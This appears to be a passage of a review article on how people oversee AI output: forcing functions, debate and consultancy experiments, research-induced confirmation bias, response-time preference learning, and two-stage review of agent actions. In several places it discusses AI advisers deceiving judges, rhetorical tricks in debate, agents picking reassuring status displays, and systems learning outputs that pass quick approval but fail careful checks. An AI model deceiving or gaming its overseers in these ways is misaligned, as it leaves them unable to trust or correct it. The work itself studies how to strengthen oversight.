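Extra time had almost no effect until people knew the reason for it. Even then, the confidence label may explain the whole effect, since no group saw the label without the extra time. People who got the uneven schedule without the label agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the comparison groups. Rastogi and colleagues think the long pauses over doubtful cases may have made the AI seem worse than it was.

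### Plans written by a language model

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two exercises that ask people to reason about an AI's plan. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with a draft based on each plan. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

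People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who considered what might fail, yet participants rated the question about what might fail as more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The control group may have been a demanding comparison, because everyone had already rated how ready the work was, which is itself a small pause for thought.

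In the raw figures, the group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, however, Ghosh and colleagues report that this group had less than half the control group's odds of being accurate. The adjusted figures also reverse the raw difference between tasks with and without errors, so they may have coded accuracy backwards. If they did, the adjusted result would favour asking about assumptions, but as it stands, the experiment is weak evidence for or against it.

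Showing people an agent's assumptions may not be enough to improve their judgments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and what a computer-using agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

The older results apply only partly to language models and agents. The studies of meals, aliens and students used separate cases that a person could judge unaided in a minute or two, with the evidence on one screen. The advice was wrong in at least a quarter of those cases. By contrast, an agent may take hundreds of actions, nearly all of them harmless. A programmer who wrote the whole program before looking at the agent's version would also have no use for the agent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that researchers had apparently not yet tested forcing as a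 defence against manipulation in longer conversations with an AI. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations.

A smaller version of answering first could still work for overseeing agents. Before opening the agent's billing code, a programmer could write down what a customer should owe after a charge and an equal refund, which gives them a specific result to check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest another adaptation, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together, so people can judge related actions side by side.

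### Does slowing people down improve oversight?

The argument for slowing people down assumes that they could find the error if they thought more. The meal experiment supports this, since people without the AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. In the second student experiment, people working alone were right on 62% of the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong. But when the AI was confident and wrong, they were right only 30% of the time, even with 25 seconds per case, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The facts they could see evidently misled both them and the AI, and the drift-diffusion model predicts that more thought will not help in such cases.

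Extra time helps only if people spend it checking. Only 15 of the 47 people in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment said they had frequently used all of it. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they kept up much of their faster pace without it, so a company that lifts a deadline may not get slower decisions. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, which found that users were often unaware of lapses in their own oversight.

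Finally, the gain on wrong advice has to outweigh the loss on right advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing makes people rely less on correct predictions too. If g is the rise in the hit rate, l the rise in the false-alarm rate and p the share of advice that is wrong, forcing reduces the total number of errors only when:

p × g > (1 − p) × l

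In the meal experiment, g was about 16 percentage points and l about 5, so the gains and losses from forcing cancel out when 24% of the advice is wrong. The actual share was 25%, which helps explain why overall performance hardly changed.

Bad actions by an agent are usually much rarer. If forcing had the same effect on a reviewer of 1,000 agent actions, 20 of them bad, the reviewer would catch about 3 more bad actions and raise 49 more false alarms. This would be worthwhile only if a missed bad action did at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Deleting a customer database would easily do that much harm, but a 30-second wait before every action would also add more than eight hours to the job.

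Better evidence can avoid this trade-off. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. When the answers came with sources, people relied more on the right ones and less on the wrong ones.

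## Judges who are given time, arguments and research

Sources help people who can understand them, but many overseers will have to judge answers on subjects they know little about. A hospital manager who thinks for an hour about an AI's description of an operation still won't know whether a surgeon would agree with it. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system with more knowledge than its supervisor "scalable oversight".

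Careful judgment is hard to study because researchers can score a judge only if somebody knows the right answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) recommends a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the AI without expert help, and researchers then use experts or an answer key to check how well they did.

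Most of these experiments use a consultancy (one adviser), a debate (two opposing advisers) or both. In a consultancy, researchers usually give the adviser one of two answers to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right 50% of the time. In an open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so a judge who always agrees will be as accurate as the AI. In a debate, each side can attack the other's case. Supporters of debate hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). If they are right, a judge only has to recognise a good objection, not think of one.

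### Judges who have not read the story

The early experiments used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. At a typical reading speed, that is enough time to read about 7% of the text. Some workers also saw short extracts supporting each answer, picked by a writer who knew the story. Others saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer.

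The extracts made people more accurate, but the arguments did not. In a pilot, the researchers also tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the choice of limit made almost no difference. Most workers in the main experiment submitted their answer before the time ran out, so a longer limit might not have made them think for longer.

The arguments may have failed because neither writer responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges had five minutes per judgment, again with the story available. Under the milder of two scoring rules, they were right 74.8% of the time with extracts alone, 72.8% with extracts and arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was significant.

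Michael and colleagues let judges read only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose from the story. Judges had no time limit, but each extra round lowered their score. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although they saw only 3.5% of the story in an average debate.

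Debate may have helped here because judges depended on the debaters for evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the gain may therefore come from finding the relevant passage rather than from testing the arguments. But Michael and colleagues also used live exchanges and trained debaters, so the judges' access to the story wasn't the only difference.

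Their scoring rule makes it possible to put a value on an extra round:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × extra rounds

A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. On average, a round of debate gave judges 0.09 units of information, more than the 0.05 deducted for it, while a round of consultancy gave them only 0.01. People who were right 74% of the time could still learn so little because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure would average −1.18, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

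Some debate judges seem to have stopped too soon. Judges ended a quarter of the wrongly judged debates after one round, before either side could answer the other's claims. In another 8%, they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in such cases. This sounds sensible, but the figures cover only mistakes, so we can't tell from them how often judges who stopped early were right.

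*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI debaters and consultants, again with judges who could not read the text. Some human judges read a finished transcript, while others took part in the exchange. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate again beat consultancy in this study and that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

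### Questioning the model

People can also question an AI however they like. Bowman and colleagues tried this with questions that each had four possible answers. Participants had no time limit on exam questions. On story questions, they had five minutes and could search the story.

| Right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
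| Person questioning the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants developed sensible habits. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up. On the exam questions, they asked about one fact at a time, or restarted the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer. But they sometimes accepted confident falsehoods they could not check. Each column covers only four people, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done exceptionally well alone.

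The gain on the exam questions doesn't prove that people had judged the model's arguments well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a simpler strategy, in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model tells them. A short calculation shows how far this could go. If people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they will be right 57.2% of the time when:

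k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.572

This gives a k of about 0.43. If people accept the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the actual 75%. This estimate may be too high, because the model probably does worse on the questions people find hard. Still, it shows that people could have achieved nearly the whole gain without evaluating any arguments.

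Recchia and colleagues found some support for this in the original data. On exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. People presumably ask more about things they find difficult, so this doesn't mean that the extra questions misled them. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference.

The strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. As the model learns more, people contribute less, and any remaining benefit has to come from their spotting its mistakes.

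### Seven minutes of conversation

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, with two possible answers per question. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, talked to a chatbot, and then gave their estimates again. They could not search the web. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

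People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

Each person got one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, so there were 192 errors to catch. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases (37.5%). In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and a few others involved slips or luck. Participants caught the remaining 40, about one in five of all the errors, through skilful questioning that drew out a contradiction or let them work out the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that such questioning may become less effective, because a more consistent or more deceptive model would contradict itself less often.

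Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them less inclined to follow its direct answer. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other participants. At those averages, a person who began at 50% would end at 74% after reading both arguments, and at 83% otherwise. Participants who had read both arguments also caught more of the model's errors, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy over all the questions.

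### Twenty minutes of research

Judges may not be able to find an error in seven minutes without a search engine. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subjects over several weeks. One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry".

Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an explanation by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and updated their estimate. The instructions said the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, recorded their screens, and gave a final estimate. This design comes closer than most to following one judgment from a first impression to a considered verdict.

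Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. The list did not help, and experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In the group without the list, a typical participant gave the right answer a probability of about 53% at first, 63% after reading the AI's explanation and 79% after the research. (These figures are converted from average log-odds, so they aren't exact averages.) Based on these figures alone, the research clearly helped.

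But participants also became more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong. The average conceals this because most of the AI's answers were right. Suppose the research simply makes people trust the AI more, and adds an amount s to the log-odds of its answer whether that answer is right or wrong. The average change in favour of the truth is then:

0.75 × s − 0.25 × s = 0.5 × s

So the average can improve even if the research never reveals an error. Participants did somewhat better than this, since they moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than towards its right ones. Yet after each had spent around 16 hours on research, their final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, no better than if they had accepted every answer unread.

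Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers, and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. The group's scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among those who had seen the AI's answers without the list. Seeing the AI's answers may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones.

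This group had only ten people, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The researchers also added the group outside the randomised experiment, so its members may have differed from the other participants. The result is a good reason to run a larger comparison, but it doesn't establish that people should work without the AI.

### Did confirmation bias cause it?

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who have just read a fluent answer from an AI that is usually right begin their research partly persuaded. They may then treat any true statement in the answer as support for its conclusion.

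The Lojban question shows how this could happen. GPT-4 explained, among other things, that both translations begin with the words for "at the funeral, I". A participant who confirms this learns that the AI knows some Lojban, but not which translation is better, because the two differ only in the verb.

Confidence can rise for good reason. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time and that each answer rests on five claims, with exactly one false claim in each wrong answer and none in a right one. Someone who checks three claims at random should raise their confidence from 75% to 88% if all three are true. They will find the false claim in 60% of wrong answers, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 35%. If people check only what is easy to confirm, they may never reach the false claim, and their confidence will rise on wrong answers too, as it did in the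 experiment.

Another possible cause is that the web pages that mislead people resemble the texts that misled the AI. If so, people who never saw the AI's answer should make the same mistakes, but the ten people's overall score can't show whether they did. Participants may also have trusted the AI too little at the start. If they confirmed several of its claims, they could reasonably conclude that it was generally reliable and become more confident even on the questions it got wrong. Comparing people who research before seeing the AI's answer with people who research afterwards would help separate these explanations.

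The experiment also can't show how the 20 minutes affected people's judgments, because everyone had the same target and gathered new information as the time passed. Five minutes might have produced the same result, or two hours might have exposed more errors. In the second wave of the study, participants could take longer and earned $15 for each right answer, but few went beyond 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether extra time helps or harms judges who start with the wrong belief. The drift-diffusion model predicts that extra time will harm them if the evidence they find is misleading.

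### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues studied judges who, unlike those in the story experiments, had reason to prefer one answer at the start. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged factual claims, such as that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Judges could ask questions, and sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

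Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in the consultancies fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both had three rounds, so the amount of discussion probably doesn't explain the difference. Debate's advantage was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point advantage could be due to chance.

The averages don't show how much a single adviser could influence people. The table shows how often judges in the consultancies were right at the end.

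| | Judge right at first | Judge wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right verdict | 90% | 75% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong verdict | 49% | 19% |

An adviser who was wrong persuaded about half of the judges to abandon a correct verdict. With the columns combined, judges rejected 37% of the wrong advice and 16% of the right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.67. The figures from Recchia and colleagues' first study imply almost the same result, with a hit rate of 37.5%, a false-alarm rate of about 18% and a d′ of 0.6. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the subjects, models and instructions all differed.

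How bad consultancy looks depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If q is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, and judges react to the arguments in the same way, their accuracy will be roughly:

q × 84% + (1 − q) × 37%

With q at 50%, as in the experiment, this gives about 60%. With q at 75%, it gives 72%, slightly more than the debates achieved. In a related criticism of the field, Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with an open consultancy by a leading model.

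For oversight, though, the cases where the AI is wrong matter most. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 agent actions are bad. If an AI adviser defended every action, a judge with the same rates as in the consultancies would catch about 7 bad actions and raise 158 false alarms. If a second AI argued against every action and the judge was right 70% of the time on good and bad actions alike, the judge would catch 14 and raise about 294 false alarms. The d′ would rise from 0.67 to 1.05, so debate would make the judge better at telling good actions from bad ones as well as more suspicious. But nobody could run a business with that many false alarms, and judgments about COVID-19 claims may not carry over to code.

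*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a similar result. Its topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a claim about American policy on them in the 1970s. Each participant read one exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The whole exchange takes two or three minutes to read.

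Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, but did not change significantly in the consultancies (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group had started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return towards 50% that would have happened anyway. The two groups' final scores differed by only about 9 points. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate would judge a related claim better. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance.

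### Persuading the judge

An AI arguing to a judge may try to inform the judge or only to win. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested the effect of selecting the most persuasive arguments. With a single consultant, selection helped the wrong side more than the right side and made judges less accurate, but with two debaters it made them more accurate. Wen and colleagues found a result similar to the one for consultants when they trained models on hurried approval, though in the debate study the researchers had assigned the model a side.

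Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared skilled people with GPT-4 in 2023. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time, partly because it argued badly for wrong answers. Newer models argue much better, so the human figure is probably the better guide to what judges face now.

A debate doesn't remove the problem if style can sway the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two AIs argue over who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: an early framing, faulty logic, technical jargon or greater length. The 369 judges had to spend a minimum time on each speech and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

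The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The effect was similar for all four tricks, but there were too few judges to confirm it for any single one. If 55% of judges would otherwise have named the culprit, a trick by the other side could reduce that to about 46%, leaving most judges wrong. If the figure had started at 70%, most would still be right.

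Liu and colleagues kept only those manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average trick is probably weaker than the ones they tested. But a debater trained to win would also keep whichever tricks work, which makes the selection fairly realistic. In training, both sides could learn the same tricks, and the effects might partly cancel. Judges were swayed even though the enforced reading time kept them from skipping the arguments. Because every judge had to wait, the experiment can't show whether a longer wait would have made the tricks less effective.

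### What the extra minutes can buy

Extra time seems to help very little when a judge hears only one side of the case. Michael and colleagues' judges spent an average of 4.0 rounds with a human consultant and 2.7 rounds on a human debate, yet they were less accurate after the consultancies. A judge can keep asking questions, and this sometimes works, but the consultant decides what to reveal. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

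An opponent already knows the material and wants to find the flaw, so the judge can spend the time deciding whether the objection is sound. The judge still has to read carefully. In 38% of the mistakes in debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest side, which a slower reading might have caught. Opposing arguments also help less if the opponent is no better than the judge at finding errors. Results with AI judges are mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them.

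Independent research can reveal an error that no AI in the exchange has mentioned, but only if the judge looks in the right place. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically when a series of small checks can justify accepting an argument that the judge could not have produced. In one example, an AI claims that a conference timetable has no conflicts. If the organiser chooses at random which requirements to check, the AI can't steer the organiser away from those the timetable breaks, however persuasive it is.

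Suppose a faulty timetable breaks at least 10% of its requirements. The chance that it passes n random checks is then at most 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 29 checks. But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect timetable will pass all 29 only about 75% of the time. More checking therefore catches more bad timetables but also rejects more good ones, unless each check is easy enough to do almost without error.

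Few answers divide so neatly into separate requirements, and Zhang and colleagues did not test their method on people. The freelancers could still have applied its underlying idea and chosen what to check independently of the AI's explanation. Someone who compares the two Lojban sentences before reading the AI's opinion will notice that they differ in one word, and can spend the 20 minutes finding out what that word means.

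## Ways to combine quick and careful judgments

Researching each of a million AI answers for twenty minutes would take about 170 people a full year. Developers can't afford that, but if they rely only on quick ratings, they miss convincing errors. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get more use out of a small number of careful judgments.

### Predicting careful judgments from quick ones

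A reward model normally learns to predict quick ratings. It could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude after hours of checking, but examples of such conclusions are expensive to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting a few careful judgments and many quick ones, then training a model on both. If quick judgments usually match careful ones on some questions but not on others, the model can learn when to rely on them.

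The researchers built two tasks. In one, people answered Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates, such as how likely it is that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They couldn't look anything up, and they had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more to revise it, and another 180 to reach a final one. In the other, people judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Volunteers gave 18,577 judgments on Fermi questions and 7,974 on political statements.

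Evans and colleagues then held back some of the final answers and had several algorithms predict them. Each answer was a probability between 0 and 1, and the algorithms' score was the mean squared error:

error = average of (predicted final answer − actual final answer)²

On Fermi questions, always predicting 50% gave a squared error of 0.138, and the best algorithm reduced this to 0.098. In square-root terms, the typical miss shrank from about 37 percentage points to 31. On political statements, the squared error fell only from 0.137 to 0.123.

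The algorithms had to predict people's judgments, which can differ from the truth. Predicting full confidence in the right answer to every Fermi question gave an error of 0.216, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people are often unsure and sometimes wrong.

To see how far quick answers could replace slow ones, the researchers removed 97% of the final answers from the training data. The lowest error on Fermi questions rose to 0.112, but the algorithm kept about two thirds of its advantage over always predicting 50%. If people used all the time they were allowed, collecting the reduced data would take about a tenth as long as collecting the full data.

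Evans and colleagues concluded that the fast and slow answers were too similar for a good test. If reflection changes little, quick answers will be decent substitutes for slow ones. The best algorithm also ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person, and pooled people's answers to the same question, so it would have no data for a question nobody had answered before. The researchers had also removed most people's own first answers to the test questions, so the experiment mainly measured how well other people's answers predict a person's final judgment.

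Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes a pilot study with paid online workers in which time made more difference. On Fermi questions, accuracy rose from 59% in the quickest answers to 79% in the slowest, which people gave after up to 320 seconds. On political statements, it rose from 56% to 65%. But squared error on political statements tended to increase with time, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. A model that predicted these careful judgments perfectly would reproduce their overconfidence.

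This work seems to have no direct successor. *Beyond Labels* (2026) addresses a related problem by choosing which kind of question to ask an expert, weighing the information each would provide against the time it takes to answer. In tests with simulated annotators based on human data, this method needed up to 85% fewer interactions than asking only for labels. But the method is designed to learn an expert's judgment from fewer questions, not to predict how the expert's view would change after research.

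Predicting careful judgments is hardest in the cases that matter most for oversight. Suppose that a quick "looks fine" survives careful checking 95% of the time in the training data. The predictor will learn to give high scores to outputs that look fine, and an AI system trained on those scores may learn to produce outputs that look fine but fail careful checking. Evans expects the same problem from training on quick judgments alone. Developers could reduce this risk by collecting new careful judgments of outputs from each version of the system, but this would offset some of the effort saved by using predictions.

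### What response times reveal

Developers could also learn more from quick judgments by recording how long they take. In the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when the evidence strongly favours one side. Suppose that choosing answer A counts as +1 and choosing answer B as −1. If v is the strength of the preference for A and a is the person's caution, then:

mean choice / mean decision time = v / a

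This follows from the model's formulas. The mean choice is tanh(av) and the mean time is (a/v) × tanh(av), so the tanh cancels when one is divided by the other.

Decision times are most useful when the choices are nearly unanimous. Suppose a rater with a caution of 1 compares a good answer with a clumsy one (v = 2) and with a dangerous one (v = 4). The rater picks the good answer 98% of the time over the clumsy one and more than 99.9% of the time over the dangerous one. If the rater made each comparison twenty times, all the choices would probably be the same, so we couldn't tell from them which bad answer was worse. But the average decision takes 0.48 units of time with the clumsy answer and 0.25 with the dangerous one, so the ratio is about 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

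*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A customer who hesitates before skipping a product probably dislikes it less than one who skips it at once. The researchers fitted a model to people's choices and response times in three existing datasets, then simulated a system with limited time to find each person's favourite option. On all three datasets, the system made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Response times added little when preferences were weak, but they didn't make the results worse.

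The formula needs the average time for each comparison, while a rater in a training dataset usually sees a comparison only once. A developer therefore has to estimate the average from other comparisons, and any error in it distorts the preference. If the true strength is 2 and the estimated time is 10% too high, the formula gives 1.82. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a training loss that corrects for such errors using a rough first guess at the strength. For a single comparison with a caution of 1, it amounts to:

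corrected strength = [mean choice − (mean time − estimated time) × first guess] / estimated time

With a first guess of 1.8, the corrected strength is 1.98. The correction works because the remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the estimated time and the first guess, which is very small when both errors are small.

Sawarni and colleagues proved that for simple reward models, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. Their method also did better in experiments, including one on AI-generated images. But they simulated all the response times with the same model of decision-making that the method assumes, so the experiments don't show how well it would work with real people.

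Response times could also help a developer notice a minority with a strong objection. Suppose that 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5), while 30% strongly prefer answer B (v = −2) because they noticed that A cites an invented source. If everyone has a caution of 1, A wins about 52% of the votes, but the average preference strength is −0.25, which favours B. The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives more weight to fast choices and, with enough data, recovers this average even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. However, it assumes that all raters are equally cautious. A careless rater who clicks without reading would also be fast, so the method would count that click as a strong preference.

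Differences in reading time can also hide differences in decision time. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes 100 seconds to read. Someone who reads 10% faster saves 9 seconds, which may be more than the difference between an easy decision and a hard one. A phone call in the middle of the task can make a clear preference look like a near tie. Li and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' attention varies, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text.

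*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around these problems by comparing times only within groups of similar judgments, such as one rater's judgments of texts of similar length. It also uses only the order of the times, from fastest to slowest. With simulated times, it needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of training on choices alone.

The method did not work with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI-written texts. These raters also had to justify their preference and say how strong it was, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the time spent on the choice itself. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide than response time to how strong a preference was. Using agreement raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

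Real response times have helped in a simpler task. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data on food choices by 42 people. Their model used 16 example choices to predict further choices by people it had not seen in training. Including response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. Choosing food requires little reading, which may be why response times were informative. Permission prompts are short too, so response times might reveal something about how people approve an agent's actions. But a fast approval could mean either that the command was obviously safe or that the user didn't read it.

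An older method used response times to correct mistakes. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016), workers labelled items so quickly that the researchers expected errors. The researchers corrected many of these by randomising the order of the items and modelling the delay in workers' responses. The method was often about ten times as fast as an ordinary majority vote. Such corrections can remove slips caused by speed but can't reveal a defect that nobody would notice at a glance.

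### A quick look first, then a careful one

In the invented example of 1,000 agent actions, 20 of them bad, two-stage review would send the careful reviewer only the 57 actions that the quick reviewer flagged, of which 8 are bad. Reviewing all 57 at ten minutes each takes 9.5 hours. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the careful one confirms the flags on 70% of the 8 bad actions and 10% of the 49 good ones.

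| Invented figures | Bad actions caught, of 20 | False alarms | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review only | 8 | 49 | 2.8 |
| Careful review only | 14 | 98 | 167 |
| Quick review, then careful review of flags | 5.6 | 4.9 | 12.3 |
| The same, with a more suspicious quick reviewer | 9.9 | 19.6 | 37.8 |

The careful check removes 90% of the false alarms, so about half of the remaining alarms are correct, compared with one in seven after quick review alone. The two stages together have a d′ of about 2.0, higher than either reviewer's. But they catch fewer bad actions than the quick reviewer alone, because both reviewers have to flag a bad action for it to be caught.

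The quick reviewer should therefore flag more readily than someone whose decision is final. In the last row of the table, the quick reviewer has the same d′ of 1.39 but flags 20% of the good actions instead of 5%. This sends 210 actions to the careful reviewer, including about 14 bad ones. The extra false alarms take up the careful reviewer's time, but most never interrupt the agent's work.

The second stage can't catch a bad action that the quick review didn't flag. The original quick review leaves 943 actions unflagged, 12 of which are bad. Carefully reviewing a random sample of 100 of these unflagged actions takes 16.7 hours and catches about 0.9 bad actions on average. That is about 19 hours per catch, compared with about 2 hours for the two-stage review. Around 40% of such samples would yield no catches.

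Random sampling is still worth some time because it shows what the quick reviewer misses. If the sample turns up a kind of bad action that the quick reviewer never flags, the company can look for others like it. Sampling also gives the quick reviewer feedback on approvals. But a single sample gives a poor estimate of how many bad actions remain. The careful reviewer would flag about 11 of the 100 sampled actions, and 10 of those flags would be false alarms, so somebody would have to investigate further.

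The assumption that errors are independent probably fails in practice. The 8 bad actions that the quick reviewer flagged are likely the more obvious ones. If the careful reviewer confirms 90% of them, the two-stage process keeps 7.2 instead of 5.6. But if the careful reviewer's overall hit rate is still 70%, the rate on the hidden 12 must be about 57%, so random sampling finds even fewer of them. Good actions that looked suspicious once may look suspicious again. If the careful reviewer upholds 30% of the 49 false alarms, 15 remain instead of 5.

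Radiologists' glances and careful readings were slightly related in this way for normal images, but not for cancers. A flag may also influence a second reviewer who knows about it. To avoid this, a company could have a different person do the second review and mix the flagged actions with the random sample, without saying which are which.

### Seeing anomalies at a glance

An AI agent can write faster than anyone can read, so even a quick reviewer soon falls behind. People take in pictures faster than text, and one informal proposal would use pictures to help them supervise AI systems in seconds.

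In the simplest version, the agent marks its activity with emojis, such as a magnifying glass for searching or a warning sign for uncertainty. Another version colours each word according to a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. More ambitious versions would turn that activity into images or video, or show hundreds of agents as a swarm of coloured particles.

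Researchers have built a chat window with coloured words, but the proposal includes no test of whether any of these displays helps people catch misbehaviour. A deceptive agent could choose reassuring emojis. A probe doesn't rely on the agent's own account, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly coloured 1% of words, an honest 500-word answer would contain five false warnings. Overseers would also need practice and feedback, as radiologists do, to learn what a normal display looks like.

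Researchers have tested more conventional displays of what agents do. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns the log of a programming agent's run into a diagram. Each node is an action, and its colour shows whether the agent was finding the problem, changing the code or checking the result. Repeated actions share a node. The logs in the study averaged about 36,000 lines, and the diagrams about 35 nodes.

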